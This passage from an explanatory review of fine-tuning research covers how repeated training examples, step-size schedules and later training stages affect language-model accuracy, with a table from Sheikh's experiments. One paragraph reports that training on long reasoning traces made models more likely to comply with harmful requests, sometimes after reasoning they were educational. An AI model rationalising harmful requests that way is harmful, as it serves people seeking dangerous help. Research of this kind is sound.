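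Unfinished answers may also explain part of this gain. Early in training, the models wrote very long answers and their scores on several unfamiliar benchmarks fell. Later, the answers became shorter and the scores rose above their original level. Ren and colleagues also found that correct answers contained more checking as performance recovered, so the models may have learned better habits as well as how to finish their answers. Either way, a developer who stopped training during the early decline would have wrongly concluded that training on mathematics could not help with other subjects.

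Longer training lowered scores under some step-size schedules but not others. Ren and colleagues trained the model for 16 epochs on the same 20,000 examples. When they gradually reduced the step size, most scores stayed level or kept improving. With a constant step size, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training, which tests of mathematics alone would have missed. Doubling that constant step size made scores fall broadly, including in mathematics. The data and number of epochs were the same each time, so this is good evidence that the training path caused the declines.

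Kopiczko and colleagues scored MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, so the score did not depend on whether the model finished its answer. Fine-tuning lowered Olmo3-7B's score both when they repeated 200 examples and when they used larger datasets once, but repetition lowered it less.

A model can also score well on reasoning benchmarks while behaving worse elsewhere. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long reasoning traces made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes. The effect was much smaller when the examples contained only short solutions. This suggests the reasoning traces were a cause, but the comparison doesn't show whether repeating them increased the effect.

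### Damage after further training

A model can also look undamaged when fine-tuning ends, then lose accuracy during the next stage of training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. One model was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. A third was trained on the same 579 problems about eight times each, but with a new solution each time.

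Sheikh then trained each adapter further on material that did not teach mathematics. The table shows accuracy on 221 competition problems, where the model always had to reason before answering.

| Stage | Repeated solutions | Each solution once | Same problems, new solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on solutions | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| After one epoch of everyday instructions | 86.0% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
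| After 20 updates on instructions, with larger steps | 59.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| After 20 updates on puzzles with bare answers, with larger steps | 22.5% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

The last three rows are alternative second stages. Only the model that had repeated the same solutions lost much accuracy. The model with new solutions had seen just as few problems, so repeating the text caused the damage. Three passes instead of eight caused little or no loss in the two tests with larger steps. In repeats of the test on instructions with larger steps, the extra loss compared with the once-trained model varied widely, from 12.6 to 61.1 percentage points.

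The damage also depended on how the next stage began. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the original weights and trained a new one, the model trained on repeated solutions scored 96.2% after an epoch of everyday instructions. Repetition had made the old adapter's weights larger, so later updates moved the model about 1.6 times as far. Sheikh proposes this as an explanation but has not tested whether it caused the damage. It would not explain all the damage, because with a new adapter this model still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained one in the test on instructions with larger steps.

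The damaged models still had the ability to solve the problems, since five updates of further reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Mixing a few of the original solutions into the next stage of training also reduced the damage. When these solutions made up 6.25% of the training examples, the extra loss fell by 89% in the test on instructions with larger steps and by 46% in the test on puzzles.
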